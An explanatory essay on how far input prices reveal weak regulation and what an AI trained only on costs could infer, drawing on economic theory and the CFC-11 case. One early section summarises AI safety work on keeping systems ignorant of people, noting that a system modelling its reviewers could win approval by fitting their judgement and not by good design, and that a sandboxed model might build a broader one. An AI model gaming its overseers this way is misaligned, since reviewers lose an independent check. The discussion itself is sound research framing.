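# Input prices as evidence of weak regulation, and what a system trained only on costs learns from them

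## The question, and why prices are an awkward kind of training data

An input price is what a producer pays for a material, a process, a service or a supplier's work, such as the 112 a pump maker pays a foundry for each rough iron casting. The price depends on physical things, like how much iron and electricity the casting takes, and on market conditions, like how many other buyers want the foundry's time. It also depends on rules. A foundry that filters its fumes and pays its night shift the legal overtime rate has costs that a less scrupulous foundry avoids, and some of the difference may show up in the price the buyer pays. So an input can be cheap because a rule is missing or unenforced, and its price then carries some information about the institutions of the place it came from.

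The question is how much information input prices carry about weak regulation, and whether anyone could recover it. People who ask this usually already know a good deal about laws and factories, but an AI system may not. It can be trained only on costs and technical data, with no statutes, newspapers or labour inspectors' reports. It might still learn something about the conditions those documents describe, because those conditions affected the prices.

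### Gaps and costs

In the simplest case, the system making the choice is an optimizer, a program that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective, usually the lowest cost here. One example is a program that goes through four thousand alloy recipes and returns the cheapest one strong enough for a bridge bolt.

A regulatory gap is a harm that no rule in force forbids or charges for, as when a country sets no limit on foundry fumes and a foundry lawfully vents them over the houses next door. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what producers do when breaches go undetected or unpunished. For example, the country may have a fume limit, but its only inspector visits each foundry once in ten years, so foundries leave their filters off. A buyer abroad may pay the same low price for a casting in both cases, though only the enforcement gap involves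 breaking the law.

Compliance cost is the extra cost of producing in the way the rules require, such as the price of the filters and the electricity that runs them. A hidden cost, which economists call an externality, is a cost of production that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller, such as the medical bills of people who breathe the fumes. The two are separate sums. If filtering costs the foundry 3 per casting and the fumes do 30 worth of damage, switching the filters off saves the foundry 3, so it can lower its quote by roughly 3 at most, and the quote doesn't include the 30 in damage.

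### Keeping a system ignorant of people

The idea of restricting what an AI system learns comes from AI safety research, where some people hope that a system that knows little about human beings will be worse at deceiving them. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" to mean, roughly, whatever a system learns about human preferences from what people say, do or approve of, and also attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking. Most safety research at the time built such models in on purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more effort on systems without them.

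Their main argument concerns auditing. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network, and human reviewers check the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of the reviewers, their approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it does have one, the design may appeal to them partly because it fits their judgement, rather than because it would work well as a transit network. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing narrows down another. The more mutual information there is between the system's outputs and the process that checks them, the less independent the check is. They add that a software error seems more likely to end very badly when the faulty behaviour draws on knowledge of what people want.

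A year later, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a specific proposal, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to make sure that the model isn't processing anything outside those subjects. The appeal is that such a system could be very good at protein folding or nanotechnology without having a detailed model of human behaviour to exploit.

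Hubinger acknowledges several weaknesses. The best STEM systems, if pushed far enough, would probably still acquire goals at odds with ours. The sandbox condition isn't quite sufficient either, since a model that considers only technical matters could build another model that considers more. Confinement to technical problems could also make the system much less useful. And the system couldn't help with research on aligning other AI systems with people, because the safety guarantee depends on its not thinking about people at all.

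Kumar and Garrabrant raise the caveat that matters most for prices, which is missing from Hubinger's discussion of STEM AI. They concede that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. The transit network in their example is for human passengers, so it is hard to specify the problem without describing them somehow. A set of abstract puzzles contains traces of its designers, and more so if they tuned the puzzles to stand in for problems that people care about.

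Neither proposal seems to have been formally revised since. Garrabrant later based the argument mainly on oversight, arguing that an overseer can more easily distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people than distinguish harmless thinking about people from manipulation. In practice, however, developers mostly train general models on enormous amounts of web text, and if they restrict learning at all, they tend to remove particular subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites virology papers as an example of material that may make a model better at assisting with dangerous biology, and describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities.

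The best-known test is by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open research problems, this made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. The result is strong, but it covers only one subject, and the same review points out that a model with a search tool can look up what its training left out. According to the Singapore Consensus, it is not known which kinds of capability filtering works for.

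Restriction to a whole domain, which Hubinger had in mind, is now found mainly in narrow systems. The Consensus describes AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as highly intelligent in one domain, with no autonomy or generality, and calls it easy to control.

### A number that laws help to set

Filters of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used depend on text having a subject. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the researchers wanted a model that had read almost nothing about AI, so they ran a blocklist over its training text to find general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human beings. They replaced the flagged documents, 9.3% of the main training set, with others from the same collection. A blocklist can find such documents because they contain words about their subject. A price list from a country with no working factory inspectorate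 doesn't mention inspectors, so a blocklist for law, labour and government would let every line through.

An engineer wouldn't think to stop it either. Ansys' *Data for engineering materials* (2021), a booklet of reference values for common engineering materials, lists density and price in one table. Stiffness and strength come next, and melting temperature a little later. This is sensible for someone choosing a material, since a part has to be light enough and affordable enough, and the engineer checks both by comparing numbers.

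Design software treats prices the same way. *Comparison of derivative-free and gradient-based minimization for multi-objective compositional design* (2025) sets up a search for shape memory alloys, metals that return to an earlier shape when heated. The search varies the recipe $x$, meaning the proportions of the elements, and minimizes a weighted sum

$$\lambda_1 f_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_2(x), \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1,$$

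where neither weight is negative. The term $f_1$ measures how far the alloy's predicted transformation temperature falls from the target, as a squared relative error. The term $f_2$ estimates the alloy's relative cost from two numbers for each element $i$, its atomic mass $m_i$ in kilograms per mole and its cost $C_i$ in dollars per kilogram. Those two numbers sit side by side in the calculation, and nothing in the method marks one of them as a fact of nature and the other as the outcome of mining law, wages, tariffs and a week's trading. If $C_i$ falls by a tenth, recipes rich in that element score better. They score better by the same amount whether somebody found a new ore body or a mine stopped treating its waste water.

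Prices are a borderline case for any proposal to keep a system inside a technical sandbox. Iron melts at about 1,538 °C however strictly a country enforces its regulations, but the price of an iron casting may well change with enforcement. In the leak that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, the choice of puzzle reflects the person who chose it. A table of melting points leaks in the same way, because people decided which materials to list. Prices leak more, because the values themselves depend on what people did, including what they were allowed to do and what they got away with.

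Leaving prices out would stop the system from learning about people through them, but it would also make the system much less useful. Engineering is largely a matter of doing something well enough for the money, and a design system that didn't know titanium costs more than steel would often propose titanium brackets where steel ones would do. Hubinger already counted narrowness among his chief worries about STEM AI, and removing prices would make it worse. Kumar and Garrabrant think designers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then have it do so either very well or not at all. They also suggest that a system trained in an artificial, computer-generated world is much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. Supplier quotes are hard to place between these two, because they contain no human speech but human conduct produced every figure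 in them.

### Three quotes for one casting

For example, a buyer wants a casting and sends the same drawing to three foundries that differ only in what the table lists.

| Supplier | Quote per casting | Power | Fume treatment and overtime pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | Ordinary | Obeys the rules |
| B | 104 | Cheap hydropower | Obeys the rules |
| C | 104 | Ordinary | Skips both |

The buyer hands the choice to a cost-trained system, which is an AI system trained on prices, quantities and technical specifications, with no text about laws, people or institutions. The system receives the quotes and specifications but nothing from the last two columns. All three castings meet the drawing. If the system only minimizes cost, it rejects A and has no reason to choose between B and C.

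B and C are very different suppliers for the buyer and for anyone living near the foundries. B's discount of 8 comes from cheap hydropower. C's comes from ignoring rules on fumes and overtime that nobody enforces, and the neighbours and the night shift suffer harm that the price doesn't show. A is not inefficient. It loses the order to both because it pays the ordinary rate for power and the full cost of compliance.

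There are three things to ask about the system here, and they need separate answers, because a yes to one doesn't bring a yes to the others. (Whether a yes to any of them would make the system dangerous is a further matter.)

One question is whether the quotes and specifications contain the information at all, whatever system reads them. Two quotes of 104 for the same drawing contain nothing that could distinguish B from C. Ten years of quotes from hundreds of foundries might contain enough to distinguish them, depending on what else varied over those years and whether anyone recorded it.

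The system's choices are evidence of whether it uses information about enforcement. Suppose it learns from past orders that foundries in C's region tend to be cheap, and starts asking them for quotes first. Its choices then depend on weak enforcement and send more work to places where enforcement is weak, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to enforcement.

To find out whether the system represents the cause, somebody would have to look inside it, or change the conditions and watch what it predicts. Inspectors might, for example, begin visiting every foundry each month, and someone might add the visits to the system's data as an unlabelled column of numbers. A system that had modelled the failure behind C's price would predict that C's quote would rise towards 112 and B's would stay the same. A system that had learned only that both foundries are cheap would keep predicting 104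 for each.

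## What a price can and cannot reveal about its causes

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) counts it as a merit of prices that buyers can respond to them without learning their causes. He supposes that tin has become scarcer, either because somebody has found a profitable new use for it or because one of the sources of supply has gone. The price rises either way, and firms that use tin start using less of it. Hayek thinks it very significant that they don't need to know which of the two happened.

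Hayek was arguing against central planning. Knowledge of idle machines, surplus stocks and local skills is scattered among an enormous number of people, and he thought no planning board could ever collect it. Prices let each firm adjust to events it doesn't know about, much as an engineer adjusts a machine by watching a few dials. This works because a price reflects the effect of an event without recording the event itself. A firm can therefore decide how much tin to buy without knowing why the price changed, but the missing information makes it hard to work backwards from the price to a mine, a law or an inspector.

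Tin still behaves this way, and law enforcement is now among the causes. In October 2025 Indonesia's president said the government aimed to close 1,000 illegal mines on the islands of Bangka and Belitung. Home (2025), a Reuters columnist, reported in *Tin breaks higher as Indonesia cracks down on illegal miners* that the London price rose 10% in a week to more than $37,500 a ton. The International Tin Association attributed the surge partly to licensing delays, unrelated to the crackdown, that had slowed Indonesian output over the summer.

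As the price of tin rose, more explanations for it appeared. When it passed $51,000 in January 2026, Indonesia's director general for minerals and coal credited the end of smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Okezone's *Penyelundupan Jadi Momok, Indonesia Sulit Kendalikan Harga Batu Bara hingga Nikel* (2026). By June, Global Times' *Price of tin, 'metal of computing power,' rises 40% within six months* (2026) named demand from AI servers as a key driver. Miningmx's *Tin price defies supply reality on scarcity narrative* (2026), relaying a Reuters analysis, attributed the rise to speculators because mine output was growing.

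In November the tin price fell from over $50,000 to $45,360 in a week because investors were worried about data centres. Indonesia had meanwhile intensified its crackdown on illegal mining, and its tin exports for the first nine months were down 14%, as Home reported in *Tin hit by AI stock rout despite physical market tightness* (2026). Anyone using the tin price to gauge Indonesian enforcement that week would have wrongly concluded that the illegal mines were reopening.

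### Reading causes from a list of prices

Several prices can reveal more about a cause than one price can. In Hayek's account, the effects of a tin shortage spread to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes of those, and to everything made of tin. The pattern may depend on the cause. If a new kind of circuit board is using up the tin, the other materials in the board should get more expensive too. If a mine has closed, demand for those materials should if anything fall, because boards now cost more to make. The tin price might be the same in both cases while the other prices differ.

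Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, made this idea precise for a market in financial assets. Each trader starts with some private information, and a "state" is one combination of what all the traders know. The traders have beliefs about how prices depend on the state, so each can infer something from prices about what the others know. In a rational expectations equilibrium, when everyone trades on these beliefs, the resulting prices depend on the state in the way the traders believed. Radner proved that if the number of possible states is finite, "generically" there are equilibria whose prices reveal all the initial information to every trader.

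The result requires different states to produce different price lists. If states 1 and 2 both lead to prices of 10, 4 and 7, nobody can use the prices to tell the states apart. If state 2 instead leads to 10, 4 and 7.1, anyone who knows which prices each state produces can. "Generically" means in all but a negligible set of economies. Two states share a price list only if every price matches. With finitely many states, only finitely many pairs could match, so a small change in the economy will normally make their price lists differ.

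When the state can vary continuously, as the strictness of enforcement can, there are infinitely many states to distinguish, and whether prices fully reveal the state can depend on how many prices there are. *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty* (Allen, 1981) showed that prices still normally reveal the state fully if it varies in few enough independent ways relative to the number of commodities.

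Together, these theorems give more reason than Hayek's tin example to hope that a price table can reveal weak regulation. However, they assume a reader who already knows how states of the world map onto prices, and they don't guarantee that the differences between price lists are large enough to notice in practice.

Grossman and Stiglitz raised a well-known objection in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, a risky asset pays $\theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a fee, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. If the price revealed $\theta$ completely, they would do as well as those who paid, so nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no information about $\theta$, and if the fee were low enough, some traders would benefit from paying it. So no equilibrium exists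 in which information is costly and prices reveal all of it.

What rescues the market in the model is noise. The supply of the asset, $x$, also varies, and traders who haven't paid can't observe it. Seeing the price then tells them no more than seeing

$$w = \theta - \frac{a\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of traders who paid, $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average supply. A high price may mean good news about $\theta$ or merely a small supply. As more traders pay, $\lambda$ rises and the second term shrinks, so the price becomes a better guide. A rather surprising result follows: making the supply more erratic leaves the price just as informative in equilibrium, because it tempts more traders to pay for information, and the two effects cancel exactly.

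The argument about incentives applies only partly to factory inputs. It covers information that somebody has to buy and then trade on. For instance, a buyer might pay auditors to find out which foundries leave their filters off, and then move its orders. If prices immediately reflected everything the auditors found, rival buyers could get the same information without paying. But a foundry already knows whether its own filters are running, and switching them off lowers its costs directly, so its quote can fall without anyone investigating. The problem of noise applies fully, since a low quote may come from idle filters or from something else that the reader of the quote can't see.

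Grossman and Stiglitz also describe a partial remedy, from earlier work by Grossman on a commodity that traders can store. Its price for immediate delivery was noisy, so traders disagreed about its future price, which led to a futures market. Uninformed traders could then learn from two prices, and the second removed the noise.

In June 2026, tin for later delivery cost more than tin available at once, which Miningmx took as a sign that no immediate shortage was behind the high price. By November the order had reversed, and Home read the premium on immediate delivery, together with low stocks, as a sign that supply was tight even though the price was falling. Comparing the two prices therefore helped to distinguish investors' moods from physical scarcity. But it couldn't distinguish the effect of the Indonesian crackdown from that of another cause of scarcity Home mentions, a 45-day maintenance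 shutdown at the world's largest tin producer.

### Two discounts and two causes

A small calculation shows how a second price helps, and when it stops helping. Suppose a country's goods sell below what they would cost if it enforced all its rules, and that there are only two possible reasons. Labour laxity, $L$, runs from 0, where every employer obeys the labour rules, to 1, where none does. Pollution laxity, $P$, does the same for pollution rules. Good 1 might be sewn gloves, which take a lot of labour, and good 2 tanned leather, which produces a lot of dirty water. Their discounts, as fractions of the full price, are

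$$d_1 = 0.6L + 0.1P, \qquad d_2 = 0.1L + 0.5P.$$

The coefficients are invented, and too large to be realistic, but they keep the arithmetic short.

A buyer finds gloves 19% cheap and knows nothing about leather. Then $0.6L + 0.1P = 0.19$, and many pairs of values fit. Labour laxity could be 0.3 with pollution laxity at 0.1, or it could be 0.15 with nobody obeying the pollution rules at all. Now the buyer learns that leather is 8% cheap. Multiplying the glove equation by 0.5 and the leather equation by 0.1, and subtracting, removes $P$:

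$$0.29L = 0.095 - 0.008 = 0.087, \qquad \text{so } L = 0.3.$$

Putting that back into either equation gives $P = 0.1$. We can calculate the strictness of two kinds of enforcement from two prices, without any direct information about the law, because the two causes affect the two goods in different proportions.

Econometricians call this issue identification. *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel's (2018) survey of the concept, defines a quantity as identified if, given the model, only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data of the kind available. Two values that fit such data equally well are "observationally equivalent". Radner's condition has the same form, with states in place of values and price lists in place of data.

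If the data don't identify a quantity, more data of the same kind, better statistical technique or a larger model won't help. The data may still narrow the possible values without determining a single one, which Lewbel calls set identification. The glove price alone puts $L$ between 0.15 and about 0.32, which rules out a country where every employer obeys the labour rules.

Cheap energy, $E$, is an obvious third cause. Suppose it contributes $0.2E$ to the discount on each good:

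$$d_1 = 0.6L + 0.1P + 0.2E, \qquad d_2 = 0.1L + 0.5P + 0.2E.$$

The discounts of 19% and 8% still fit the old answer, with $E = 0$. They fit $L = 0.22$, $P = 0$ and $E = 0.29$ equally well, in which case the tanneries treat all their waste water and the country has cheap power. Every mixture of the two cases also fits. The buyer can still say that labour laxity lies between 0.22 and 0.3, but can no longer tell whether there is any pollution laxity.

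The price of a third good can distinguish the two cases. If aluminium, which takes a lot of electricity to make, has a discount of $0.1L + 0.1P + 0.5E$, that discount is 4% in the first case and nearly 17% in the second. In a linear example like this one, the buyer needs at least as many prices as causes, and the goods must respond to the causes in sufficiently different ways. A second brand of gloves with the same coefficients as the first would add no information. Real prices have many causes, including exchange rates, freight, subsidies and a supplier's short-term need for cash, and the buyer needs another price for each one.

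The buyer in the example also had a large advantage in being given the coefficients. A cost-trained system would have to obtain them. Technical data could supply some, since a specification sheet may list the electricity that goes into a ton of aluminium, but it won't show how much a glove maker saves by ignoring overtime law.

The traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model learn what prices mean by watching many rounds, and in each round they eventually see what the asset paid. A system that never sees a measurement of $L$ or $P$ has nothing comparable to check against. It could replace the two causes with their sum, $S = L + P$, and their difference, $T = L - P$, and write

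$$d_1 = 0.35S + 0.25T, \qquad d_2 = 0.3S - 0.2T.$$

These equations give exactly the same discounts as the originals. All the information about enforcement is still there, but nothing in the prices favours "labour" and "pollution" over "sum" and "difference" as the way to divide it up. (Which division a trained model would actually settle on is an empirical matter.)

### Causes that move every price together

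So far another price has always been able to help. With some pairs of causes it can't. Take a country where wages are low because the legal minimum is low and workers have few other jobs to go to. Take another where the legal wage is higher but employers withhold part of it and nobody stops them. Let $W$ be the fraction by which lawfully low wages reduce the cost of labour, and $V$ the fraction by which withheld wages reduce it, both measured against the same reference wage. If labour makes up a share $s_i$ of the cost of good $i$, its discount is

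$$d_i = s_iW + s_iV = s_i(W + V).$$

Either cause lowers the price of gloves a lot, because labour is a large share of their cost, and lowers the price of aluminium only a little. Data on ten thousand goods would give a very precise estimate of the sum $W + V$ but not of how much each cause contributes. A sum of 0.3 could be all lawful, all theft or any mixture. Lewbel lists this problem, called perfect collinearity, among the common reasons why identification fails. The two variables always move together, so no regression can separate their effects.

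The earlier calculation also depends on this distinction. Its result, $L = 0.3$, could be read as labour laxity only because the example ruled out lawfully low wages at the start. The prices showed that something had made labour cheaper, and whoever wrote the equations labelled it "laxity". If both causes are allowed, the same two prices would fit a country with low wages and excellent labour inspectors.

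Radner's theorem that ties between states are rare doesn't help here, because it treats ties as coincidences that a slight change in the economy would remove. The tie between $W$ and $V$ is structural, because both reach the price through the same line in the employer's accounts. For example, polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels, is cheap for a mix of lawful and unlawful reasons.

Employers probably find it easier to withhold pay in some trades than in others, so the price patterns produced by lawful low wages and withheld wages would not be exactly proportional. This small difference would make the two causes separable in principle, but perhaps not usefully so. Suppose lawful low wages take $0.60W$ off the price of gloves and $0.10W$ off leather, while withheld wages take $0.61V$ off gloves and $0.10V$ off leather. If $W = 0.3$ and $V = 0$, the true discounts are 18% on gloves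 and 3% on leather. But if a clerk records the glove discount as 18.3%, the only solution becomes $W = 0$ and $V = 0.3$. An error of 0.3 percentage points makes a country where nobody withholds wages look like one where withheld wages explain the entire discount.

Separating such causes requires data on something that affects one but not the other. Lewbel recounts that Philip Wright met this problem in 1915, when he noticed that what looked like a demand curve for pig iron, a foundry's raw material, sloped upwards, as if buyers wanted more iron when it cost more. Demand had been shifting from year to year, so the points traced out the supply curve. In Lewbel's textbook version, the remedy is a variable such as income, which shifts demand but has no direct effect on supply. With data on income, an economist can recover the slope of the supply curve, though not that of the demand curve.

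A dated list of labour inspections could help separate the effect of enforcement on wages from the effect of the legal minimum, if the inspections made employers pay what they owed and left the legal wage unchanged. A longer price history couldn't replace that list. If every labour-heavy good became more expensive in the same month, the cause could be a new inspectorate or a higher minimum wage, and the prices would look the same.

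## How weak enforcement lowers a price

A foundry that leaves its fume filters off saves a little on every casting but risks a fine. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argues that people weigh such choices like any other, by comparing what they expect from an offence with what they could get by using their time and money differently. On this view, some people become offenders because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because their motives do. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it also applies to the foundry owner.

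Suppose an offence brings a gain $Y$, the probability of conviction is $q$, and the punishment is worth $F$ in money. Becker's expected utility from the offence, with the letters changed slightly, is

$$qU(Y - F) + (1-q)U(Y).$$

If the offender cares only about the average result in money, this becomes $Y - qF$, the gain minus the expected penalty.

For a producer, the gain from breaking a rule is the compliance cost it avoids. Let $c$ be the base cost of a casting made without regard to the rule, and $k$ the compliance cost. Obeying costs $c + k$ and disobeying costs $c + qF$ on average, so a producer that takes the cheaper course has a cost of

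$$c + \min(k,\, qF).$$

Competition then pushes the price towards this figure, because a foundry that quotes much more will lose the order to one that doesn't.

Take $c = 100$, $k = 12$ and a fine that comes to 80 per casting. If the inspectors catch 5% of offences, the expected penalty is 4, which is less than 12, so the foundry leaves its filters off and the price is 104. If they catch 20%, the expected penalty is 16. The foundry now complies and the price is 112. (These are the quotes of foundries C and A in the example of the three suppliers.)

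### What the price responds to

With the other numbers fixed, the price changes with the detection rate as follows.

| Share of offences detected | Expected penalty | What producers do | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Break the rule | 100 |
| 5% | 4 | Break the rule | 104 |
| 10% | 8 | Break the rule | 108 |
| 20% | 16 | Comply | 112 |
| 50% | 40 | Comply | 112 |

Firms switch to compliance when detection reaches 15%, where the expected penalty equals the compliance cost. Below that point, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.8 to the price. Above it, the price doesn't move because nobody is breaking the rule. A reader who knows $c$ and $F$ can therefore estimate detection fairly exactly from a price of 104, but can infer only that it is at least 15% from a price of 112. An inspectorate could lose half its staff and let detection fall from 40% to 20% without changing any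 quoted price.

The effect of a stricter rule on the price also depends on enforcement. Suppose the government demands better filters and the cost of complying, $k$, rises from 12 to 20. Where detection is 5%, the price stays at 104, since nobody was buying filters anyway. Where detection is 20%, the expected penalty of 16 is less than the new cost of complying, so every foundry switches its filters off and the price rises from 112 to 116. Anyone who took the rise as a sign of tighter regulation would be right that the rule had become stricter, but would be wrong to conclude that fumes had fallen, because the foundries are no longer filtering them.

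Different regulatory conditions can also produce the same quote. A quote of 104 implies an expected penalty of 4, which could be a 5% chance of losing 80 or a 1% chance of losing 400. Becker mentions a common opinion among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. If they are right, two countries with the same $qF$ could have quite different foundries. Similarly, a quote of 100 is consistent with either a regulatory gap or a rule that nobody enforces.

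All this assumes that the saving reaches the buyer. Suppose small foundries escape inspection and can produce at 104, but can make only 40% of the castings that buyers want. The rest must come from large foundries, which are inspected and need a price of 112. Buyers will have to pay 112 for the last castings they need, so the small foundries have no reason to charge much less. The price then stays at the full lawful level even though 40% of the castings come from unfiltered furnaces, and the owners of those furnaces keep the saving of 8.

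Economists call the share of a cost change that shows up in the price its pass-through. It is one in the formula and zero for the small foundries, but it can also lie in between. A single foundry with no rivals and a straight-line demand curve maximizes its profit by passing on half of any saving, so a saving of 8 would lower its price by 4. Assuming full pass-through when it is incomplete makes enforcement look stronger than it is. In this case, a reader would calculate an expected penalty of 8 instead of 4, and a detection rate of 10% instead of 5%.

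### A banned gas that was cheaper and worked better

The best-documented real case is that of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries reported that they had ended CFC production by the start of 2010 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, recounts that by 2013 it was falling more slowly instead. In May 2018 scientists reported extra emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, which they thought only new illegal production, probably in East Asia, could explain.

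A month later, The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* traced much of it to small factories in Shandong province. Zhang Wenbo, who made refrigerators there, told the reporters that he'd had a choice between a cheap foam agent and a cleaner, more expensive one, and that his firm had survived by choosing the cheap one. Nobody had come to check. During the interview, four officials arrived and ordered the factory closed.

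The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile been asking Chinese firms what they used. Its report *Blowing It*, published that July, concluded that use of CFC-11 in rigid foam was "widespread and pervasive". Of the 21 producers of foam ingredients that EIA's sources spoke to, 18 confirmed using the gas, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). The 21 were firms that agreed to talk, so they were not a random sample of the industry, which had some 3,500 small and medium-sized companies.

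The interviews give rough values for two terms of the formula. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* reports one company's statement that the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne, and EIA's range for fines of 5,000 to 1 million yuan. A foam maker that used 100 tonnes a year would have saved 100,000 yuan by choosing CFC-11. Even with the largest fine, it would have lost money on average only if its chance of being fined exceeded 10% a year. With the smallest, it could have been fined nineteen times a year and still saved money. Confiscated stock would add to the penalty, though probably not enough to make CFC-11 the more expensive choice for a firm that expected only the smaller fines.

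The detection rate was evidently low. One company told EIA that local officials telephoned before inspections so that it could shut down for the day. Another kept some HCFC-141b "just for show". According to China Daily, the authorities dealt with 14 CFC-11 cases between 2010 and the middle of 2018 and seized 84 tonnes. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that unreported production worldwide averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. If half of even the lowest figure was Chinese, the 84 tonnes amounted to less than three days' output. Seizures are a crude guide to $q$, since the authorities also demolished plants, but a $q$ as high as 10% seems unlikely.

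A manager at a lawful chemical company told The New York Times that CFC-11 was cheaper and also foamed better, and the firms EIA spoke to agreed. Stephen Andersen, a former US environmental official, said that legal alternatives cheaper than CFC-11 existed, but small manufacturers seemed not to know of them or didn't want to pay to convert their equipment. Complying therefore meant accepting worse foam or buying new machinery, so the price gap of 1,000 yuan understates the burden. An optimizer weighing both price and performance would have faced no trade-off, because CFC-11 beat HCFC-141b on both.

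Regulation had also been raising the cost of compliance, as with the stricter filter rule. HCFC-141b damages the ozone layer too, though less, and the Chinese government was cutting its supply ahead of a phase-out in foam by the end of 2025. Shao Changying, an environment official in Shandong, wrote that the surging price of HCFC-141b had pushed some foam makers back to the black market. If he is right, tightening one ozone rule encouraged firms to break another. This remains a hypothesis, and Dialogue Earth cautions that nobody knows exactly why production restarted.

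It is less clear whether foam buyers benefited, because the evidence concerns the price of the gas. Zhang's remark about survival suggests that competition left him little room to keep the saving, as one would expect with thousands of small rivals. But the blowing agent is one of several ingredients, so even if foam makers had passed on the whole saving, the price of a finished panel would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the price of the gas, and panel buyers could easily have missed it.

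The findings of the inspections that followed were very different from EIA's. In the second half of 2018, the environment ministry checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in raw materials at 10 of them, China Daily reported. It also destroyed two production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes. Hou (2019) reported in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* that officials concluded significant consumption of the gas in China was "impossible". In a separate check of 19 foam enterprises, the authorities found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating six, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

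Firms may have cleaned up after the story reached the newspapers, or hidden their stock as they had before. Euronews (2018) reported that the ministry admitted the companies involved typically conceal their operations. Some of the people EIA spoke to may also have exaggerated, but laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated, and the air measurements are hard to explain if there was almost no CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues note that the inspections found only small amounts relative to the emissions.

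Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about a quarter, or 18,000 tonnes (give or take 6,000), between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level of 2008 to 2012. Most of what remained probably leaks from old foam and equipment. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used measurements from South Korea and Japan, downwind of the suspected factories, to estimate that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 less than its average for 2014 to 2017. That accounts for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points, and nobody has identified where the rest came from.

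Two other chemicals help to date the change. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 in the process. Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 declined one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. Production therefore seems to have dropped in 2017 and 2018, partly before the scientists' warning, which fits Zhang's account that officials first told him about the damage in 2017. Montzka and colleagues rule out the pandemic because it began too late, and think the likely cause is stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere. The decline appears to have lasted, at least for CFC-12, and Ma, Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence of a successful phase-out in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026).

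The case supports the first half of Becker's mechanism fairly well, since firms broke a rule when doing so was cheap and safe, and apparently stopped when it became less safe. It gives much less support to the idea that someone could have detected the violations from a price list. Air samples from remote stations revealed them, and interviews were needed to find the price involved.

### Dear contraband and cheap oil

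CFC-11 is also unusual because banned goods often cost more than they otherwise would. When the law forbids a product outright, its makers have no lawful method to switch to, so no $k$ caps the price, which becomes $c + qF$. With a fine of 80 and a detection rate of 50%, a product that costs 100 to make sells for 140. Becker makes a similar point about theft in a footnote. If thieves compete freely, their takings should roughly cover their time (including any spent in prison), their equipment and compensation for risk.

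The price of CFC-11 presumably also included compensation for the risk of punishment. It was still cheaper than HCFC-141b because the risk was small and HCFC-141b was expensive. A serious crackdown should have raised the price of CFC-11. Whether an illegal product looks cheap depends on what it is compared with. A casting from an unfiltered furnace is cheap compared with a lawful casting, while contraband is expensive compared with its own production cost. A system trained on costs would therefore miss much illegality if it looked only at low prices.

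Sanctions reverse the relation between enforcement and price because the risk falls on the buyer. Suppose a refinery would pay $B$ for an ordinary barrel of oil. If buying a sanctioned barrel brings an expected penalty of $qF$, the refinery will pay at most $B - qF$ for it, so *stricter* enforcement lowers the price. A low price for sanctioned oil would therefore be a sign that buyers take the sanctions seriously, rather than a sign of absent inspectors, as it is for castings.

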